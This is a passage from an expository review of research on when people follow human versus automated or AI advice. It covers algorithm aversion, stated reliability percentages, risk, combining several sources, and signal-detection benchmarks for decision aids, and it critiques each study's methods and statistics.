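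Descriptions can also favour the machine. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, a dissertation that used an airline luggage-screening task, participants depended more on "novice" automated aids than on "novice" human advisers. People may expect even a novice machine to be consistent, but assume that a novice human has not yet learned the job. However, participants relied significantly less on automated aids they believed to be experts when those aids made errors.

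People can also learn about reliability by working with both advisers. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors* (Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, 2015), participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and what they believed was another person. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary, participants initially preferred the automation but shifted towards the human over repeated trials.

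Merritt and colleagues found that participants often disregarded both advisers. Among those who used the advice, people who liked the automation better than the human came to rely on it more during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither liking nor trust predicted which adviser they relied on. Because the early shift towards automation depended on which adviser people liked better, it is weak evidence that people in general start out favouring the machine.

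It is hard to predict how feedback would have changed the airmen's choices. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) studied people working with two aids at once in a simulated building search. They adjusted their reliance to each aid's performance, although one aid's reliability also affected how much they relied on the other. After an obvious error, they were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error. An airman who saw the controller make a bad mistake might therefore have turned to the drone. But Ross paired humans with humans and robots with robots, so her participants never had to choose between a human and a robot. The drop in reliance on "expert" automation in the luggage-screening study suggests that people can also judge a machine harshly when it performs worse than they expected.

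### Recent comparisons of people and AI

Few studies have examined conflicts between human and automated advisers. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) described theirs, *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, as one of the earliest. They gave 804 people conflicting investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human. People were more willing to follow either adviser if they had a favourable attitude to that type of adviser. The study compared attitudes and willingness to take risks rather than levels of stated accuracy, so it can't show whether reliability figures would have outweighed those attitudes.

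More researchers have asked people to choose who should make a decision for them or for others. Much of this work concerns algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than a person. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) points out that some earlier studies gave participants little information about the algorithm's accuracy, or less than they gave about the human's. That could make a sensible preference for the option they knew more about look like a prejudice against machines.

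In three experiments, 841 people compared a human with an algorithm for financial or romantic decisions. The options differed in the benefits they offered and in how much control they left to the participant. Both factors affected people's choices, and there was little sign that people rejected algorithms by default.

Performance figures also influenced choices in a much larger study, Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024). About 9,000 people chose between pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic, who would decide on bank loans or on releasing defendants before trial. They saw each decision-maker's rate of loan defaults or of crime by defendants, along with its error rates for white and minority applicants or defendants. Of these measures, the default or crime rate influenced choices most. But these people were choosing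 a policy for others, whereas the airmen had to act on the advice themselves.

The preference for a human seems to be stronger in medicine. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment by Longoni and colleagues that offered people a free diagnosis of stress. 40% signed up when a human clinician would make the diagnosis, compared with 26% when a computer would, although the accuracy information was identical. *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (2025) found that patients even preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI with more accurate information. But in the question they were asked, the AI option involved no contact with a doctor, so patients may have been giving up some accuracy to keep that contact.

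People don't have to choose between a clinician and a more reliable AI if the two work together. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 3,000 Americans chose between imaginary medical visits that varied in how well the AI performed and whether a clinician was present. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI*, the AI's performance mattered more, but a clinician's presence increased the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%.

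On average, across many kinds of task, people slightly prefer humans to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. So if one person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. The paper also concludes that this aversion is changing rapidly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

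According to MIT Sloan's (2025) summary, a second meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Finding a target on a satellite image hardly calls for personal treatment, so we would expect the airmen to follow the AI when it was more reliable and the human when the two were equally reliable. On average they did, though some evidently didn't see the AI as more capable even when its reliability percentage was higher.

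The adviser people say they trust may not be the one they would follow. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people's preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice did not predict how they used it. Language models can be similarly inconsistent. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), they rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when they saw both track records and had to bet on one, they chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had performed worse. The airmen's tendency to favour the human is more informative than questionnaire answers would be, because their choices were more like bets than ratings.

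*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and three colleagues in which the advice stayed the same and only its stated source, a human or an AI, changed. People revised their beliefs by similar amounts under either label. But they were weighing a single adviser against their own judgement, so a preference that shows mainly when people choose between two equally reliable advisers could easily go unnoticed.

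## Does higher risk move people towards the human or the machine?

Higher risk doesn't consistently move people towards either the human or the machine. Raising the risk of a decision can worsen both possible mistakes, worsen only one, or just make the story more alarming, and people respond differently to each. The two studies that address the question most directly did not separate these effects, and their results appear to contradict each other.

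Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, asked 40 participants to choose routes for a military convoy. A human aid recommended one route, while an automated map pointed to another. The danger of attack was low, moderate or high. Participants followed the human less when the danger was greater, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, used the same software with 126 students. Students who saw more risk in the situation trusted the human more, which looks like the reverse of the earlier result.

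Pearson and colleagues did not vary the danger, however. Every student saw a map of past bomb attacks and enemy territory around three routes. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a different route from the one that looked safest on the map. Students made a single choice, filled in questionnaires on their trust in the officer and the map, and then rated how risky the situation had seemed. Perceived risk may therefore not have caused the trust. Finding the officer convincing could have led a student both to trust him and to think the city was dangerous.

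The relationship was also weak. Students whose risk rating was one standard deviation above average trusted the officer about a fifth of a standard deviation more (a standardised coefficient of 0.20). A general tendency to trust people was a much stronger predictor (0.50). *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports a second analysis of the same students, which also took workload into account and gave a coefficient of 0.23 for risk.

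The two studies found effects on different measures. Lyons and Stokes found a shift in the routes people chose, but no difference in how much people said they intended to rely on each source. Pearson and colleagues found a difference in what students said, but perceived risk did not predict which route students took, and the numbers who followed each source did not differ significantly.

Reported trust may be a poor guide to behaviour when people have nothing to lose. In Chancey and Handley's *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2016), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable. The experimenters told half of them that poor performance would prolong the session without extra pay. In that group alone, trust helped to explain how the system's errors affected what people did. The students in Pearson and colleagues'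 study faced no such penalty.

The automated source in the convoy task also gave little direct advice. It was a map of past attacks, and participants had to work out which route it favoured. Pearson and colleagues concede that it was "not true automation", and it was closer to Skitka's gauges than to a computer that recommends a course of action. In Lyons and Stokes's high-risk scenario, the human's route always went against the record of past attacks, and the human gave no reasons for it. Participants who rejected the human's route may simply have preferred evidence they could inspect. Neither study stated how reliable the two sources were, so we cannot tell which choice was better.

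The results may also depend on who takes part. *Leading the Convoy* compares the same students (average age 19) with 29 special-operations personnel (average age 38). The military group rated the risk lower (an average of 3.1, against 4.5 for the students) and more often took the third route, which neither source had recommended (p = 0.011). An experiment with only two options would not have shown that they were more willing to reject both recommendations. They followed the officer about as often as the students did, but a comparison with so few people could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points.

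### Which mistakes does the risk make worse?

A clearer test would state how reliable each source is and which mistakes become worse as the risk rises. Skitka's distant airport scenario made both mistakes equally worse, so the best choice stayed the same, but her unsafe neighbourhood scenario made only one mistake worse, which can change the best choice. If the story only becomes more dramatic, the best choice doesn't change, so any shift in people's choices must come from something other than the stated odds and payoffs.

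The convoy task doesn't quite fit this scheme. An ambush is presumably as bad on one route as on another, so greater danger should make both mistakes worse. But Lyons and Stokes raised the danger by increasing the potential for attack on the routes, and the map showed that potential, so the evidence changed along with the stakes.

Experimenters can raise the cost of every mistake equally by fining people for wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films and let some of them consult an AI. The study deliberately used questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. For some participants, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

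With these small stakes, people asked the AI for advice less often. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in one experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another that reminded people of the stakes before every question. Among those who could consult the AI, the share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. But nobody had told the participants how often the AI was right. The money may have made them think harder about whether to believe it, so these results may not show how stakes affect people who know a machine's reliability. The participants also had no human adviser to consult instead.

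### When only the machine's mistakes become worse

*Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents* (Liehner, Brauner and colleagues, 2021) varied both risk and stated reliability. The 43 participants each decided 108 times whether to send a package by automated vehicle or have a person deliver it. The screen showed the vehicle's past record, which corresponded to a reliability of 60%, 80% or 100%. Manual delivery never failed. Depending on the trial, a failure could harm only the vehicle, valuable goods, bystanders, or both goods and bystanders.

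Participants automated 64% of deliveries when only the vehicle was at risk, 73% when goods were at risk, 36% when bystanders were at risk, and 42% when both goods and bystanders were at risk (F = 51.20). The kind of harm evidently mattered more than the amount, since adding valuable goods did not make people more cautious. Reliability had a larger effect. They automated 27% of deliveries at 60% reliability, 45% at 80% and 89% at 100% (F = 160.24).

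Liehner and colleagues report the same effect size for risk and reliability, a generalised eta squared of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the factor explained all the variation in people's scores. That is too high to be consistent with their F ratios. Their averages and standard deviations imply about 0.36 for risk and 0.64 for reliability.

The two factors also interacted (F = 13.46). The next table shows the share of deliveries that participants automated, calculated from the published averages.

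| | Vehicle 60% or 80% reliable | Vehicle 100% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| No bystanders at risk | 54% | 97% |
| Bystanders at risk | 18% | 82% |

Avoiding the vehicle near bystanders was sensible when it could fail. The researchers set the profit from manual delivery within 10% of the vehicle's expected profit. At 80% reliability, automating a delivery therefore gained at most $400 of imaginary money on average, and it carried a one-in-five chance of a failure that might injure someone. Manual delivery was perfectly safe, so choosing it is not evidence of prejudice against machines.

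The results for the 100% reliable vehicle are harder to explain this way. A vehicle that never fails can't hurt anyone, yet bystanders still reduced automation by 15 percentage points. Liehner and colleagues reasonably suggest that participants may not have taken a perfect past record as a guarantee.

They also wonder whether participants under-used the perfect vehicle, because participants did not always choose it. But by their own account of the payoffs, manual delivery was just as safe and paid 10% more in half of the trials. Someone interested only in profit would have automated half of these deliveries. With no bystanders at risk, participants automated nearly all of them, so if anything they used the vehicle too much.

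Each screen also showed a recommendation from an engineer, an AI or a statistical program. Participants said they had followed each of the three about half the time. This is the experiment's only comparison of human and automated advice, and it shows no preference for either. But no trial showed conflicting advice from different advisers, and participants may have misreported whose advice they followed.

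People may also take more risk because a machine warns them reliably. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) had students watch a simulated balloon inflate and press a key to stop it. Each pump earned 0.01 yuan, but students lost a balloon's earnings if it burst. In the third experiment, with 51 students, a warning could flash when the balloon was about halfway to bursting. It appeared on 80%, 50% or 20% of trials, and the screen showed the percentage before each trial.

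Students took more risk when the system was more reliable. On balloons that did not burst, they averaged 37.4 pumps when reliability was 80%, 34.6 when it was 50% and 32.5 when it was 20%. The effect was large (F = 47.36, partial eta squared = 0.54).

Good warnings did not necessarily make students reckless. The balloons burst at anywhere from 20 to 80 pumps, so a student who saw the warning at pump 30, and understood it, could safely continue to pump 54. More frequent warnings gave students more chances to do this, and the number of burst balloons did not change significantly. Chen and Zhang estimate that a stronger sense of control accounts for only about a fifth of the effect.

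The balloon result may not extend to machines that give false alarms. Chen and Zhang's system sometimes failed to warn but never gave a false alarm. Chancey's dissertation on the signalling experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports that reliability affected how people responded to alarms only when the system was prone to false alarms, and how they responded to silence only when it was prone to misses.

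### When only the story becomes more serious

Liehner and colleagues also changed the setting while keeping the payoffs the same. Participants automated 56% of deliveries in a warehouse, 54% in a city and 52% in a hospital, where the package was a liver on its way to an operating room. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.011). This may be because participants imagined that an accident in a hospital would do more harm.

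Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) ran a stronger test in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They asked 143 students to choose between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and a human expert with a 60% chance. Students then drew a playing card to find out whether their choice had succeeded, and earned €4 if it had. The pack matched the stated odds, so they had little reason to doubt the figures.

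Each student read one of six stories. Three were about serious matters (driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files) and three were about trivial ones (dating, recipes and weather forecasts). The algorithm was the better choice in all six, but only 51% of students chose it in the serious stories, compared with 71% in the trivial ones. With samples of this size, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 36 percentage points.

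Filiz and colleagues found that each extra point of seriousness, on a scale from 0 to 10, reduced the chance of choosing the algorithm by about four percentage points. They had expected the opposite, because they thought people would pay more attention to the odds when more was at stake.

Caring about the people in the stories doesn't explain this, because a missed tumour harms the patient whether a doctor or an algorithm missed it. A student who thought about the patient as well as the €4 had even more reason to choose the algorithm. Students could still reasonably prefer the doctor if they expected the algorithm's mistakes to be more serious, or wanted a person to answer for them. The stories also differed in more than their seriousness. Some students may think a human should judge criminal cases, however good the software is.

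Earlier evidence on the effect of serious consequences was mixed. Filiz and colleagues cite one study in which reluctance to use algorithms varied with the context of the decision, and another in which the size of the consequences made no difference. Neither study made it clear that the algorithm was more reliable or paid people according to the result.

The alternative to the machine may matter as much as the danger. Students in Skitka's aircraft scenario had gauges as the alternative, and they did not shift towards either source when the airport was further away. In the stories by Filiz and colleagues, the alternative was a human expert, and more students chose the expert when the subject was serious. Danger may therefore make a person more appealing without making people more suspicious of computers. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this, but researchers could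 test it by repeating the serious and trivial stories with gauges in place of the expert.

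## How well do people use a stated percentage?

People are fairly good at using stated percentages to tell which source is more reliable, but worse at giving each source the right weight. Most of the experiments so far tested only the first skill. A student choosing between an algorithm with a 70% chance of success and an expert with a 60% chance only had to notice that 70 is more than 60. The size of the difference matters when there are more than two sources, for instance when three weak sources agree and contradict a strong one.

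### Weighing six sources at once

In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, Ota, Ciston and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game to study how well people use a stated percentage. In each round, the correct colour was equally likely to be red or blue. Participants scrolled past six squares, each showing one source's prediction and the percentage chance that it was right. They then guessed the colour, with no time limit, and immediately learned whether they were correct. Across five online experiments, 140 participants each played about 300 rounds.

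The sources were of three kinds, which the researchers explained in advance:

- Sources above 50% (55% or 65%) were usually right, so their squares were evidence for the colour shown.
- Sources at 50% were no better than a coin toss, and participants should have ignored them.
- Sources below 50% (45% or 35%) were usually wrong, so their squares were evidence for the other colour. A blue square from a 35% source is as good a reason to guess red as a red square from a 65% source.

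The ideal weight for a source that is right with probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, log[p/(1 − p)], as with the votes of independent experts. The player should guess blue if the blue squares have a greater total weight than the red squares.

| Stated reliability | Odds of being right | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.54 | −0.62 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
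| 65% | 1.86 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |

These weights rise faster at higher percentages. Going from 80% to 95% adds more weight than going from 55% to 80%. One 95% source should outweigh two 80% sources that contradict it, but not three. Outweighing it with 55% sources would take fifteen of them.

Ota and colleagues tested only percentages from 35% to 65%. Within that range, participants gave more weight to the more reliable sources, but they also followed sources that were right only 50% of the time. For the two experiments in which no source was usually wrong, the next table shows how much one square of each kind affected choices, as a share of the effect of a 65% square. The shares are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

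| Source | Ideal | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 55% | 32% | 49% | 42% |
| 50% | 0% | 26% | 20% |

A square that carried no information therefore had about half as much influence as one from a 55% source.

Participants also made poor use of sources that were usually wrong. In an experiment where all the sources were 50%, 45% or 35% reliable, the 45% squares had almost no effect, and the 35% squares had less than half the effect that 65% squares had in the matching experiment. It would help to explain both results if people were drawn towards whatever colour is on the screen, because this would add to the influence of a source that is usually right and work against one that they have to reverse. Participants gave less weight to the squares they saw first, especially in this experiment, perhaps because reversing the predictions took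 up memory.

These errors lowered accuracy only slightly when no source was usually wrong. Participants were right in 64% of those rounds. Someone who weighed every source perfectly would have been right about 67% of the time, and someone who ignored the percentages and just counted colours about 62%. The game gave people little reason to weigh the sources carefully, so the results may underestimate how well people could weigh them if more depended on being right. When all the informative sources were usually wrong, accuracy fell to 58%, although perfect weighting would still have given about 67%.

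### How far off were the weights?

Ota and colleagues also estimated that participants treated 50% reliable sources as 54% to 62% reliable, 55% sources as 62% to 73%, and 65% sources as 82% to 91%. Participants seem to have seriously overestimated nearly every source that was right at least half the time.

But the size of the overestimate depends on the model's assumption of probability matching, which means that someone who thinks blue is 65% likely will guess blue 65% of the time. If someone with the same belief guessed blue 90% of the time, the model would put their belief at 90%. The researchers acknowledge that choices alone can't separate what people believe from how they choose, and that participants may even have treated the percentages as less different than they were.

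Participants were pulled towards the 50% sources whether or not this assumption holds, but the size of the pull depends on it. If participants judged the differences between percentages correctly and chose more consistently than matching implies, the published estimates suggest they treated a 50% source as about 52% to 55% reliable.

Ota and colleagues offer three explanations for why people followed a source that was no more accurate than a coin toss. Seeing a colour repeatedly may have made it more appealing. Participants may not have believed that a source could be completely uninformative, since people normally expect others to tell them something useful. Or they may have deliberately used the 50% squares to break ties when the other evidence was balanced, which would be harmless.

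### Did people know what had influenced them?

The tie-breaking explanation implies that people knew what they were doing. In two of the experiments, participants rated after each guess how much the squares with one randomly chosen percentage had influenced them, on a scale from −50 to +50. In the experiment without misleading sources, ratings rose by 5.4 points for each additional 65% square that matched the participant's guess, 3.3 for each 55% square and 2.1 for each 50% square. Ota and colleagues concluded that people were well aware of what influenced them, including the uninformative 50% squares.

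The scale makes that conclusion less certain. Its top end read "I responded according to the colour the squares indicated", so participants could have answered by checking whether their guess matched the squares, without knowing why they had made that guess.

Comparing individuals is a better test, because if people know what influences them, those whose choices were more affected by a source should report more influence from it. Ota and colleagues found this pattern for the 65%, 55% and 35% sources but not for the 45% source, and in only one of two experiments for the 50% source. People therefore seem to have some idea of how much they rely on informative sources, but it is less clear that they notice when a worthless source influences them.

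### Does any percentage increase trust?

Stating a source's accuracy may make it more persuasive even when the figure should make it less so. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that, in a deception-detection task, stating the machine's accuracy increased people's trust in its predictions even when the figure was only 50%. Higher figures increased trust further. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, a stated accuracy of 50% had almost the same effect as no figure at all. A clear explanation doesn't always solve the problem, though. It persisted in Ota and colleagues' study even though they explicitly compared their 50% sources to a coin toss.

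*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that people who knew the false-alarm rate of an automated target-recognition system trusted it more than people who didn't, but trusted it about equally whether the rate was low or high. Equal trust may have been reasonable, because the system was equally reliable overall in both cases.

### Being told and finding out

People can learn how reliable a source is from a description, such as a stated percentage, or from experience, by watching it succeed and fail. In research on gambling choices, people who read the odds tend to choose as if rare events were more likely than they are, while people who learn from outcomes can underestimate that likelihood. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

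In a 2016 conference abstract, *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues proposed looking for the same gap in how people respond to automated warnings. They noted that most studies of automation let people discover its reliability through use. Their experiment would either describe the reliability of a phishing warning system or let people experience it, then compare how much they trusted the warnings, whether they obeyed them and how good their decisions were.

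In the full study, published two years later, Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments in which people identified phishing emails with the help of an automated system. The researchers varied the system's reliability, whether they described it to participants, and whether participants received feedback. Feedback brought both reported trust and trust shown in behavior closer to the system's actual reliability. Describing the reliability increased only reported trust.

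This suggests that a percentage can change people's opinion of a machine without changing how they use it. But the feedback on emails may also have taught people to recognise phishing, as well as to judge the system. The students in Skitka's aircraft study, who could not inspect the engines, responded strongly to descriptions of reliability, as did the French airmen. Descriptions may therefore affect behaviour more when people have little other information.

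People don't always judge an aid's reliability better from experience than from a stated percentage. The students in Skitka's simulator study still underrated their aid after a long session with it. In Ota and colleagues' game, people saw stated percentages and got feedback after every guess, yet they still followed the 50% sources. But that feedback only told them whether their final guess was right, not which sources had misled them.

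### "80% correct" or "20% wrong"

The same reliability can also sound different when stated as a success rate or an error rate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. The researchers told one group that 80% of its recommendations were correct, told another that 20% were wrong, and gave a third no figure. The AI was actually wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, and each of those 10 had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

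The table shows how often students misclassified that type of sample, first with the AI's wrong advice and then after the researchers switched the AI off.

| What students read about the AI | Errors with wrong advice | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of recommendations wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of recommendations correct | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

In Vicente and Matute's study, students who read that 20% of the advice was wrong made significantly fewer errors than those given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. In that half, the error wording and the accuracy wording did not differ significantly (p = 0.997). Across the whole assisted phase, the data are compatible with effects ranging from the error wording preventing about 19 percentage points of mistakes to causing about 5 points more. These data support a weaker claim than the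 paper's conclusion that emphasising the risk of error protects people better than emphasising accuracy.

The error wording had no obvious downside, since students given either figure did about as well as the others when the AI was right. A general warning that AI can make mistakes had less consistent effects. Participants who saw it followed wrong advice less often in the researchers' second experiment, but there was no significant difference in the third.

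Earlier research on wording is also divided. Vicente and Matute cite a 2005 study by Lacson and colleagues in which people used a diagnostic aid differently depending on whether it was described as 80% correct or 20% incorrect. They also cite work by Kim and Song, who found that people were less willing to accept an AI's recommendations when they were given a figure than when they were not, and that it made no difference whether the figure was worded as accuracy or error.

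Kim and Song's result seems to contradict the deception-detection study, in which any figure increased trust. This may be because people assume different things about different machines when they have no figure. A figure of 80% disappoints someone who expects an AI to be nearly perfect, but if people doubt that a machine can detect lies at all, even a poor figure may make the machine seem more credible, because it suggests that somebody has tested it.

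### What the aircraft scenario could not detect

Skitka wrote that the students in her aircraft study responded to the percentages in "very rational ways". They usually chose the source with the higher percentage, but that only requires knowing which number is larger. A student could badly misjudge what 50%, 80% and 90% mean and still get all 12 untied choices right by ranking them in the correct order.

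This also weakens the scenario as a test of discounting. If a student mentally took nine percentage points off the gauges' reliability because they were not automated, gauges rated at 90% would still seem better than a computer rated at 80%. The student would make no mistakes when the figures differed, and the discount would show up only when the figures were equal, where Skitka's evidence was weakest.

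The scenario was also unlikely to reveal the bias that Ota and colleagues found most clearly. If people give every source a little extra weight just for making a recommendation, that weight cancels out when one computer disagrees with one set of gauges. If two sources disagreed with one, it would favour the two.

In the car and reactor scenarios, the best choice depended on how likely a fault was, so students needed to know more than which source was more reliable. The odds that a source is right are more than twice as high at 90% as at 80%. Students who saw little difference between the two figures would have been more willing to act on a warning from the less reliable source, even if they weighed the consequences sensibly. Misjudged percentages may therefore also explain some of the choices that Skitka attributed to an action bias.

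A version of the aircraft scenario with more instruments could test whether people can combine reliabilities. Suppose a computer that is 95% reliable points to engine 1, while two independent gauges, each 80% reliable, point to engine 2. The computer is slightly more likely to be right, at 54%. If a third such gauge also points to engine 2, the gauges are more likely to be right, at 77%. A student who weighs the figures correctly will get both cases right, while one who always follows the source with the highest figure will get the second wrong, and one who always follows the majority will get the first wrong.

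## What happens when people also have their own judgement?

People who can judge the evidence for themselves usually rely too little on a good automated aid. They do better with it than without it, but often worse than if they had always followed its advice. They also accept some of its wrong answers, so the same experiment can show both under-reliance and over-reliance.

Most of the experiments so far asked people to choose between two outside sources, such as a computer and gauges, or a drone and a soldier. In most real work, people weigh the computer's advice against their own opinion. A radiologist, for example, has also looked at the scan, and a pilot can see the runway. Nobody tells them how reliable their own opinion is, so knowing that an aid is right 93% of the time isn't enough to show which is more reliable.

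### Combining an aid with one's own perception

Signal detection theory describes how people and machines decide whether something is present when the evidence is noisy. Cases with a signal produce more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two ranges overlap. An observer answers "yes" when the evidence passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. One with a d′ of 2 and no bias towards either answer is right 84% of the time if half the cases contain a signal. Moving the cutoff changes how often the observer says "yes", but not d′.

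Suppose a person has a d′ of 2, an aid has a d′ of 3, and their errors are independent. If both can report how strong their evidence is, the best method is to add the two amounts together, weighting each by its source's d′. The averages for signal and no signal are then 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 units apart, and the standard deviation of the total is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. Dividing 13 by 3.6 gives a joint sensitivity of 3.6. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the general formula:

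d′(joint) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

With a d′ of 3.6, the person and the aid together would be right 96% of the time, compared with 84% for the person alone and 93% for the aid alone.

Many aids answer only yes or no, which hides how strong their evidence was. According to *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), a person and a yes-or-no aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, instead of the 1.4 that the formula gives. If the aid's d′ is 2, the best they can reach together is about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

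The best way to use a yes-or-no aid is to accept weaker evidence of a signal after a "yes" and require stronger evidence after a "no". In the example above, the person should override the aid only when their own evidence strongly contradicts it. They would then be right 95% of the time, overriding about 1% of the aid's right answers and 38% of its wrong ones, so even an ideal user would follow most of the aid's mistakes.

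### How far people fall short

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's use of an aid with this ideal. In three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The dominant colour made up about 52% of each image. The experimenters told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time and, after each image, whether their own answer was correct. The aid's simulated evidence came from a separate source, so its mistakes were independent of the participants' mistakes.

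The first two rows of the table come from average results in the first experiment. The other rows show what someone with a d′ of 2 could have achieved.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the aid | 2.0 | 84% |
| Participants with the aid | 2.6 | 90% |
| Always obeying the aid | 3.0 | 93% |
| Best use of a yes-or-no aid | 3.3 | 95% |
| Best use of an aid that also rates its evidence | 3.6 | 96% |

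The other two experiments gave similar results. Across all three, the aid raised sensitivity by 0.54 on average. Participants still fell 1.00 short of the ideal, and 0.29 short of what they would have achieved by relying entirely on either themselves or the aid, whichever was more sensitive.

In two of the experiments, the aid rated the strength of its evidence, and participants knew that a higher rating meant it was more likely to be right. A rating of 0.3 meant about a 71% chance of being right, and a rating of 2 meant more than 99%. Participants could have followed the aid when its rating was high and relied on their own judgement when it was low, but they seem to have ignored the ratings. Their sensitivity improved by 0.48 in the first experiment, which had ratings, and by 0.55 in the second, which had none. In the third, which had both ratings and a points system, it improved by 0.58,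 which was not clearly better.

Bartlett and McCarley think that participants moved their cutoffs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. Another explanation fits the data equally well. When participants disagreed with the aid, they may have given way at random, some almost always and others almost never. Under the first explanation, people override the aid mainly when they are confident, while under the second, confidence makes no difference. The researchers favour the first because it implies more consistent behaviour across people, but they did not test the two against each other.

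An aid should be more useful on harder tasks, where people's own judgement is less accurate. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* by having students sort shapes into circles and ellipses. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%. Students identified each aid by its avatar and could learn its reliability from feedback. In the first experiment, 36 students used one aid, or none, for a whole session. On hard shapes, the better aid raised accuracy by about one percentage point over working alone, which could have been chance. It did not help on easy shapes.

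In the second experiment, with another 36 students, the aid changed from trial to trial. Students were significantly more accurate on hard shapes with the better aid than without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the aid's benefit on hard shapes disappeared, but only their efficiency measure, which is based on response times, supports this.

Wrong advice lowered accuracy more on hard shapes than on easy ones. In the first experiment, accuracy was eight percentage points lower after wrong advice than after right advice on hard shapes, and four points lower on easy ones. The true effect may be larger, because the researchers excluded four students who got fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the better aid was wrong. The researchers took these scores as a sign of inattention, but these may have been the students who relied on the aid most.

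### Does it help to know the aid's error rates?

Knowing how often an aid gives false alarms can make people's answers more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 participants looked for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. The target-recognition system had two settings and was right 83% of the time on both. One setting gave false alarms in 12% of the empty images and missed 22% of the mines, while the other gave false alarms in 24% of the empty images and missed 10% of the mines.

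Participants who didn't know the false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when the system was set to do so. Those who knew it hardly changed between settings, which is reasonable, since mines were equally common in both. But they were not significantly better than the others at telling mines from empty seabed. Across both groups, participants averaged 81% or 82% correct with the system, compared with 84% in their second block of images without it. Practice may account for some of this difference, as they had scored only 70% in their first unaided block. Still, a person who is right 84% of the time should be able to reach about 90% with such a system if the person's errors are independent of the system's.

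The experimenters' explanation may have limited the benefit. Their script gave the false-alarm rate as a share of "the trials", when it was a share of the empty images, so it overstated the number of false alarms twofold. It described the change in missed mines in words, without figures. The printed script also links the higher false-alarm rate to detecting fewer mines, when that setting detected more, though this may be a misprint.

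Participants might have found it more useful to know how often the system was right when it marked a mine and when it didn't. On the first setting, 87% of its marks were real mines, and it was right 80% of the time when it made no mark. On the second, the figures were 79% and 88%. With these figures, participants would have known to check the marks more carefully on the second setting and the unmarked cases more carefully on the first.

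People can also under-use advice when money is at stake. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022), participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. Each participant had a high-reliability AI, a low-reliability AI or no AI. The AI's recommendations improved performance, but participants gave them too little weight. Those with the more reliable AI were more likely to follow its advice to pass, but no more likely to follow its advice to bet. The payments rewarded risk-taking, so advice to bet may have made little difference because participants were already inclined to bet.

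### When an AI and a human have the same description

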